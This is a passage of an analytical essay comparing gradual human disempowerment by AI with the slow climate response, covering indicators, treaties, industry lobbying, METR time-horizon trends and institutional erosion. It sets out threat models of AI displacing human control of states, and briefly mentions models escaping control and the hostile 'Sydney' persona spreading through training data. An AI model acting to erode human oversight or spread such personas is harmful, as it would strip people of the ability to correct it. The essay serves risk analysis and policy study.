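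The fifth step makes the problem hard to correct, because a remedy in one area can do damage in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies can also spend part of their AI profits on lobbying and advertising to win weaker rules, which let them earn more. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry used its profits this way for decades.

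If they are right, societies would have to notice and correct the loss of influence, as they have to with CO2. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), an overview of the field, lists several things that make every AI risk worse, including races between developers, failures to coordinate and companies that accept known risks for profit. These closely resemble the free-riding and the resistance by incumbents that may have slowed climate policy.

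### Early warnings, but no CO2 record

People warned about AI earlier in its adoption than they warned about fossil fuels. Kulveit and colleagues trace this concern to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002, two decades before chatbots came into wide use, described a future in which evolutionary pressures slowly erode human values. When Revelle's group warned about CO2 in 1965, fossil fuels already powered most of the world economy.

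Revelle's group had Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which gave the cause of the problem as a single number that anyone could check. Charney's group then estimated how much warming a rise in that number would cause. With AI, researchers can measure possible causes of disempowerment, such as how much computing power companies buy or how well a model does on a test. But nobody has a formula for converting those figures into lost human influence, or even a unit for measuring influence.

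Kulveit and colleagues accept that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a state serves people, so they propose tracking many indicators instead. The table lists some, each with a reason why a change in it would be hard to interpret.

| Area | Proposed indicator | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of GDP that goes to workers | It can also fall because companies gain market power. |
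| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI makes | A manager may sign every decision and understand few of them. |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people made | Many works mix human and AI contributions. |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships with AI | Some users would otherwise have had no company at all. |
| State | Complexity of laws | Laws were getting longer before AI. |
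| State | Use of AI in courts, policing and policy | An official may use AI to check a decision or to avoid making one. |

They also want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to watch for AI in activities such as lobbying that turn economic power into political power. They leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

Some indicators could be misleading for years. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all human tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wage figures would hide the coming collapse from a government for most of that time, much as aerosols from burning coal hid part of the warming.

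Even well-measured indicators can be ambiguous, as the 2026 studies of young workers show. The Stanford study *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount shows no discernible fall.

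All three findings can be true, because they cover different countries and measure different things. AI may be making it harder for beginners to find work in some occupations without yet reducing total employment. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so timing alone can't show whether AI is responsible. Even clear evidence about jobs would answer only part of the question, because someone can keep political influence after losing a job, and someone still employed may only approve whatever an AI system recommends.

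Late recognition would therefore recur in a different form. Specialists measured the cause of climate change decades before most of the public heard about it, whereas public worry about AI has come before good measurements. Most US adults already think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Governments may come under pressure to act while nobody can tell them how large the problem is or whether their response is working.

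Regulators then face a choice that Chesterman takes from the technology scholar David Collingridge. They can act early, when action is easy but they do not yet know which risks to address, or wait until the risks are clearer and the remedies more expensive. When Schelling's panel chose to wait on CO2, it at least had a way to measure what it was learning.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that counteracts it, particularly organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers have gone on strike for limits on AI, protesters have gone on hunger strike, and activists have tried to spoil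 the data companies use to train models. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

Resistance can also begin before there are good indicators. Jedlička points out that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI really caused it. People may even act just because they expect very powerful AI, and change how governments and companies develop it. He calls this a social singularity because society would change abruptly before the technology did.

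Kulveit and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that humans would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that gain from AI would use their growing wealth to influence both the voters and the state. Limits on AI also mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more reason companies have to get round the limits.

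The 2025 paper does consider negative feedback. It discusses regulation, taxes and cultural norms, and explains why each might fail. But it treats them mainly as proposals, when people would probably demand some of them anyway. It also discusses revolt only briefly, suggesting that police and armies equipped with AI could predict and suppress it. Jedlička is right that disempowerment is unlikely to proceed smoothly and unopposed.

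The resistance might still not be strong enough. People have organised against fossil fuels for decades, but total CO2 emissions are still at a record high. The machine-breakers also failed to stop factories from mechanising, and the British government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little direct effect. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. He names fossil fuels as a risk that people may grasp only once it is deeply entrenched.

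The polling is weaker evidence for resistance than it looks, because people can say that AI is developing too fast without giving anything up. Many French, Swiss and American voters wanted climate action but voted or protested against higher fuel prices. Limiting AI might similarly mean more expensive legal advice, slower medical research or the loss of a helpful tutor. Asking people what they would give up to slow AI down would be more informative.

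### What restraint would cost a country

In the ten-country example of free-riding, a country that cuts emissions alone loses 2.5. Suppose that holding back on AI has the same cost and benefit, but that a country also loses 0.5 in economic and military power to each rival that does not hold back. A country that holds back alone then loses 7, because it loses a further 4.5 to its nine rivals.

A climate treaty benefited its members once four countries joined. An AI treaty needs at least six, because countries that hold back also lose power to those that don't. With five members, each would lose 1, and with six, each would gain 0.5. If all ten countries hold back, none loses power to another, and each gains 6.5, as with the climate treaty. Rivalry therefore makes it more dangerous to hold back first but doesn't reduce the value of a full agreement.

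But a country that adopts AI suffers some of the harm itself. Climate policy mostly benefits foreigners, whereas a country that keeps its citizens in work or its courts under human control gets much of the benefit. In the example, a country would hold back alone if doing so spared it domestic harm worth more than 7. The numbers are invented, and the balance will vary by policy. A country would lose little power by requiring a human official to decide welfare claims, but could lose a lot by limiting AI in weapons or scientific research.

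Kulveit and colleagues worry most about the second kind of limit. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Governments face similar pressure in defence and diplomacy, where those that rely on people could fall behind those that rely on AI.

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost of restraint | Money | Money and relative power |
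| Where the benefit falls | Mostly abroad | Partly at home |
| Who must act | Everyone who burns fuel | A few developers and chip makers, but also everyone who replaces people with AI |
| What outsiders can check | Fuel sales, power stations and forests | Large data centres, but hardly how people use a model |

Some agreements are easier to reach on AI than on climate because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and most of their chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of advanced chips, whereas many countries have their own coal. So far the United States has used this power mainly against a rival, by restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

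Controlling chips would help less against gradual disempowerment than against a single dangerous model. People would lose influence through millions of separate decisions to use AI in place of a person, and existing models are good enough for many of those uses. Some of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

Companies may also feel they have to replace people because a competitor will if they don't. A national government can deal with this by imposing the same rules on all of them at once.

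Some governments have regulated AI without waiting for others, as Finland and Sweden did with their early carbon taxes. Jedlička notes that China introduced binding rules for generative AI in 2023 and the EU adopted a strict AI law in 2024, while the United States relied largely on voluntary measures. He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different effects in these places, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. However, neither China's rules nor the EU's aim mainly to preserve people's economic or political influence, and China's also strengthen the state's control over what people can read.

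### The Paris Call

Governments and AI companies tried to cooperate on 9 November 2026, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Six governments and ten companies signed a declaration that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and it stayed open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI.

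The signers agreed to develop a common framework for testing the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive results, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build in ways to shut down their models and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text includes no penalties for breaking these commitments.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the French declaration. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The ten-country example would predict that the United States and China would not sign, because they have the most advanced AI industries and so the most relative power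 to lose. Their absence is weak evidence, though, because a government can have many reasons for not signing.

Participants could not easily trust one another to show restraint without a way to check. Canada's first-day text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification, but the declaration does not set up inspectors.

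The declaration deals with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. It does not mention workers who lose their jobs or citizens who lose influence, and it treats the wide adoption of AI as a goal. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, adopting AI that is safe in every other respect could still disempower people, so even full compliance with the Paris Call would not prevent disempowerment.

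Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Al Jazeera reported this in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline is tight but plausible, since governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention in about 15 months, partly by leaving out binding limits on emissions.

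Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI governance, compares AI with climate change. Action on climate is difficult even though the crisis is slow and scientists largely agree about it. AI moves fast, experts disagree about it, and governments are even less willing to coordinate. In 2024 the UN found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and about a hundred countries had joined none.

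He also criticises writers who say what "we" should do about AI, because the governments and companies that hold the power have different interests. Governments control markets and infrastructure, but a few companies decide what to build and when to release it.

Scientific agreement about AI would probably help less than Chesterman's contrast implies, since most of the delay on climate came after governments had accepted the problem. He also holds that major institutional change requires a crisis, which may be more worrying for gradual disempowerment. He notes that by mid-2026, cybersecurity fears following the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were beginning to change governments' attitudes. Unlike a cyberattack, which has a date and victims, a slow loss of influence may never produce an event like the discovery of the ozone hole. A crisis could therefore lead governments to regulate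 other AI risks but not this one.

Free-riding would recur in a changed form. Countries have more reason to act alone than they do on CO2 when a policy's benefits stay within the country, but less reason when the policy affects military or economic power. A treaty on that second kind of policy would need more members before joining was in a country's interest.

### An industry with money to defend

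AI companies are already spending heavily to influence US policy. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of figures from the *Financial Times*. OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled since the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's had nearly tripled. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Anthropic alone outspent the chip maker Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

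Lobbying spending rose again over the summer. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September, more than any other large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the US watchdog group POGO, notes that the increase came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation. Climate lobbying followed the same pattern in 2009.

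Less is still being spent on AI lobbying than was spent on climate lobbying in 2009. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year on all the issues they lobby about, including AI, compared with the $362 million that all sides spent on climate lobbying in 2009.

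AI companies and their leaders have put much more into elections. Before the 2026 midterms, they gave over $180 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, and to groups that do not have to name their donors. That figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which says the industry is following the example of oil and drug companies and, more recently, cryptocurrency firms.

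The largest network of AI industry super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that these super PACs want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. The industry therefore organised politically while most AI rules were still proposals, whereas many of the utilities Stokes studied fought clean-energy laws only after those laws had passed.

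A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Its donors include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit connected with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose a single candidate for Congress in New York, Alex Bores. As a state legislator, Bores had written a bill to regulate AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he lost in June but said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

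The networks then became more cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

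Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, as did the super PACs' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the campaign against regulation, because Democrats did well across the country and voters were weighing many other issues. But the industry's reluctance to fight openly for contested seats supports Jedlička's view that resistance has already begun to matter.

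The AI industry's political spending is far smaller than the sums that depend on AI's growth. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 5,000 times what the whole industry and its leaders gave to political groups before the midterms. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic would need about 13 years of sales to cover the commitments. It can meet them only if sales grow a great deal, and a rule that slowed the replacement of human work could threaten that growth.

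AI chips create less lock-in than coal plants do, because companies usually replace the chips after several years. But contracts and debts can outlast the chips, and lenders will want the data centres they financed to stay busy.

### Companies that disagree and governments that want the product

Oil companies had been powerful for decades before anyone proposed a climate treaty. The AI industry is much younger, and its leading companies are funding opposing sides in fights over regulation. This should make it easier for governments to pass some laws. But electric utilities were also divided over the US climate bill, and it still failed.

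The disagreement may also matter less for gradual disempowerment than for other risks. The two networks differ over how strictly governments should regulate AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic both earn money when customers use AI for work that people would otherwise do. A company can sincerely want strict safety tests and still lose money from a tax on AI that replaces workers, one of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Chesterman sees a similar pattern across the industry, with companies increasingly accepting regulation in theory but opposing specific proposals.

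Governments are less likely to restrict an industry if they want what it sells. They wanted cheap energy, and many still subsidise fossil fuels. AI offers them economic growth and military strength, and it could make governments themselves more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if governments can control them, would not take bribes, form factions or refuse orders for reasons of conscience. A government that wants more control over its citizens would find this attractive, so it would have less reason to limit AI.

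In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace both the ecological crisis and much of the danger from AI to an economy whose goal is endless growth. Competition and the pursuit of profit reward speed over safety, and more efficient machines often lead people to produce more instead of using fewer resources. They propose caps on resource use and want governments to aim for well-being instead of GDP. Their account helps to explain why officials might not notice people losing influence, since GDP could rise throughout. It is less convincing as a full explanation of delay, because some growing economies have cut pollution. Britain's emissions fell by half while its economy grew, though that figure excludes emissions from making the goods it imports, and governments in growing economies phased out CFCs.

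Resistance by incumbents would recur, and of the three causes it already has the most direct evidence. The group with something to defend could also grow well beyond the AI companies. Jedlička expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc that includes the companies' employees, suppliers and service firms. A hospital or tax office that had dismissed its clerks would have reason to join, because it could no longer work without AI.

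Lock-in could begin before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe how students and employers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If few people train as accountants for ten years, a government that then wants human accountants back may struggle to find people who can teach them.

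## Would a response as slow as the climate response come in time for AI?

Annual CO2 emissions grew to about 1.7 times their initial level during a 30-year lag in the climate response. One widely watched measure of AI grows by the same factor in less than three months.

The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

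If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in three years, growing about 1,000-fold. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person nearly 14 years of full-time work. Three years is a short lag by climate standards. After the Charney report, governments needed nine years just to take up global warming together. Nine years of doubling at this pace would multiply task length by a billion, though a trend extrapolated that far is not reliable.

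The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time, which has changed. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated it at about 196 days for all models released since 2019 and 131 days for those released since 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | about 48 times |
| 131 days | 7 times | about 330 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 1,000 times |

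In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. With a doubling time up to 10% longer or shorter, horizons would grow by a factor of about 550 to 2,200 in three years. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But at the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

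### What task length leaves out

A thousandfold increase in task length would not mean that people had lost a thousand times as much influence, or even that AI had replaced a thousand times as many workers. In a separate note that January, one of the measure's main developers at METR (2026) explained that doubling the time horizon does not double automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes people longer to fix. For some work, AI would also have to succeed at least 98% of the time before anyone would hand the work over.

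METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take months involve other people. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one without any feedback, and METR has no tasks that could be used to distinguish the two. The same author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

Models are also much weaker at some kinds of work. In earlier tests, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a computer screen, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers automatically.

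Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore smaller than it looked. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since March 2025, though, because the best models had already passed it by then.

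Models look less impressive on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a comparable doubling time for those tasks.

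Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If task lengths in real work grew as fast as those in the tests, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about a year and a half, which would hardly help a society that takes decades to respond. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, the gap between test results and real work will keep growing.

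### How fast would the effects spread?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent and would like regulators to find faster ways to test drugs.

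The history of electricity supports those who expect AI's effects to come gradually. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David described how American factories got large gains from electric motors only about four decades after the first power stations opened. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

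AI could still spread faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and networks that companies already have. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. It had spread faster than personal computers and the internet did, but people used it in at most a few percent of working hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish surveys with official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%. These studies show that wide use can come well before large effects, but not how long the gap will last, because both predate models that can finish a day's work alone.

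Another reason to expect speed is that AI now helps build better AI. METR's staff studied this from inside Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays their estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They think AI probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

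Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Patel (2026) interviewed two of them in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil, of Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep finding large improvements with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil doubts the evidence for this is strong enough, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel has moved towards the faster view, and wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

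Forecasters can overreact too. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a model reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the longest time horizon had risen to 27 hours, not far from her original guess, though METR had changed the tasks since then.

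Counting from Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper, a response as slow as the Kyoto Protocol would take effect in 2051, 11 years after even Erdil's median date. A response as fast as the one to ozone loss would take effect in 2040, the same year as Erdil's median date. If Kokotajlo or Patel is right, both would come far too late.

However, full automation is different from disempowerment. People could lose much of their influence before AI can do every job, or they could keep the vote long after most of them have stopped working.

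### Could people simply switch it off?

CO2 stays in the air after a power station closes, but a company can withdraw an AI service within a day. OpenAI blocked users in Italy from ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data, and restored the service four weeks later. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that get round online blocks.

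So withdrawal is quick but incomplete, and it can't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Even after an AI system is withdrawn, the text it produced can influence later systems. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

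A closer counterpart to committed warming would be influence that people could not quickly regain even if companies stopped using AI. The best-documented example is the loss of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients may explain part of the fall.

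*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, does report a randomised trial, with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Neither study shows that a whole profession would lose its skills. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will stop training for work they expect AI to take over, but they give no measurements.

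Evidence on how hard it is to rebuild a dismantled institution comes from outside AI. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, and attempts to revive the office over the next three decades failed. A government that replaced its tax inspectors or court clerks with AI might find it just as hard to restore those jobs to people, but no government has yet made such a change on a large scale and then tried to reverse it.

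AI companies such as Anthropic have already made spending commitments, though investors can write off a data centre as utilities wrote off coal plants. It is still unknown how hard investors would fight to avoid that loss, and whether governments would let them take it.

Some people have already become attached to AI services. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model to paying customers within days. Organisations' dependence on AI could matter more, as their dependence on ordinary software suggests. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals went back to paper for a week. A hospital that had replaced its clerks with AI could not do that. Few hospitals have replaced their clerks, however,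 so this too is a projection.

All of these losses would probably take years or decades to reverse. Training a surgeon, for example, takes over ten years and requires a teacher who knows the job. That is still much faster than the centuries CO2 stays in the atmosphere, so the losses from AI would be easier to reverse, provided that people still had the power to order it.

### When the harm weakens the means of correction

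Warming does little damage to the institutions that societies use to correct it. Droughts and floods can strain a government, but voters and judges keep their powers as CO2 builds up. In December 2019, 40 years after the Charney report, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands still had the authority to uphold an order that the Dutch government cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

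Gradual disempowerment would weaken the voters, courts and parliaments themselves. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. They therefore compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, whose rulers can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

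AI could also free a government from its dependence on soldiers and police, whom even an oil-rich ruler needs. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated forces would not hold back in this way. Courts could lose power less visibly. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complex for citizens to use without AI.

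Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on other institutions to make up for one that fails shifts the burden onto institutions that AI is weakening too. A state income for people who have lost their jobs would shift it onto the state. So would regulating AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, which would also give the state power over what they read. Giving voters more control over the state would help with both, but it would make more depend on voters' opinions, which AI-made media may be shaping.

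The argument's first premise, that states listen to people because they need them, has mixed support. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War went on to tax the rich much more heavily than countries that did not. Yet the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and France in 2001, and neither took away anyone's vote. Both still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so these cases show only what happens when a state no longer needs conscripts. Ross's findings on oil states also conflict with Haber and Menaldo's.

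A state that needs its people does not always treat them better, either. Agustina Paglayan found in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite her to support a different account, in which states provided public education because they depended on their citizens. People had some leverage because the state needed them, but laws, parties and unions determined what they got from it.

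The second premise is that AI can take over the work of the state. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject this in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, some officials will always be in a position to refuse. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument can hold even if AI replaces far fewer than all officials, because a government that needs only a tenth as many police officers can choose the most loyal ones.

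A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a loss of corrective power matters. Suppose a society can now muster 100 times the effort that a correction requires, and that the correction fails once it requires more effort than the society can muster.

| Effort required | Years left if society's power holds | Years left if its power halves every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | No limit | about 33 |
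| Doubles every ten years | about 66 | about 22 |
| Doubles every year | about 6.6 | about 5.5 |

The loss of power makes little difference if the problem grows fast, because growth alone uses up the time available to respond. If the problem grows slowly, the loss of power takes away most of that time, and it limits the time to respond even when the problem has stopped growing. Slow change is therefore less reassuring for AI than for a problem that leaves institutions intact. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect slow change, also want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and this calculation gives them another reason to do so.

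### Acting while people still hold power

One reply is that people would not wait until they were powerless. Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe about AI, and gives the example of a bank run. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Such reactions can be fast. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, and three days later the US government guaranteed all its deposits. If people came to believe that AI was about to take away their influence, voters and legislators might respond within months.

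But the bank's customers could see their balances, and the government knew what it had to guarantee. With AI, a frightened public might demand a ban on the products it finds most annoying while the tax office automates with little notice. The reply also depends on people acting early, possibly while wages are still rising. Many voters who accepted the science of global warming still rejected higher fuel prices. They could change their minds years later and vote with the same power as before, but a society that puts off a decision about AI might not have that chance.

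How late a response could come and still work may depend on what AI replaces first. Suppose AI does most paid work by 2040, but elections still decide who governs, and people still staff the courts, the police and the army. Displaced workers would be a majority of voters, and could elect a parliament that taxed the owners of AI or reserved some decisions for people. Even in 2050, such a parliament could stop the losses and repair much of the damage if the government could collect the tax and enough people still had the skills to take back the work they wanted. People would still have lost income and influence for years, much as climate delay has added tenths of a degree of warming.

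Now suppose that governments automate first. By 2035 most people still have jobs, but AI systems run the police and the tax office, a few AI companies supply most of the state's revenue, and officials can no longer explain the laws they apply. People still vote, but a new government that wanted to reverse course would depend on the companies for money and on their systems to carry out its orders. A response that year could fail even with low unemployment and a growing economy. If AI research speeds itself up as Kokotajlo expects, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would be too slow in either case.
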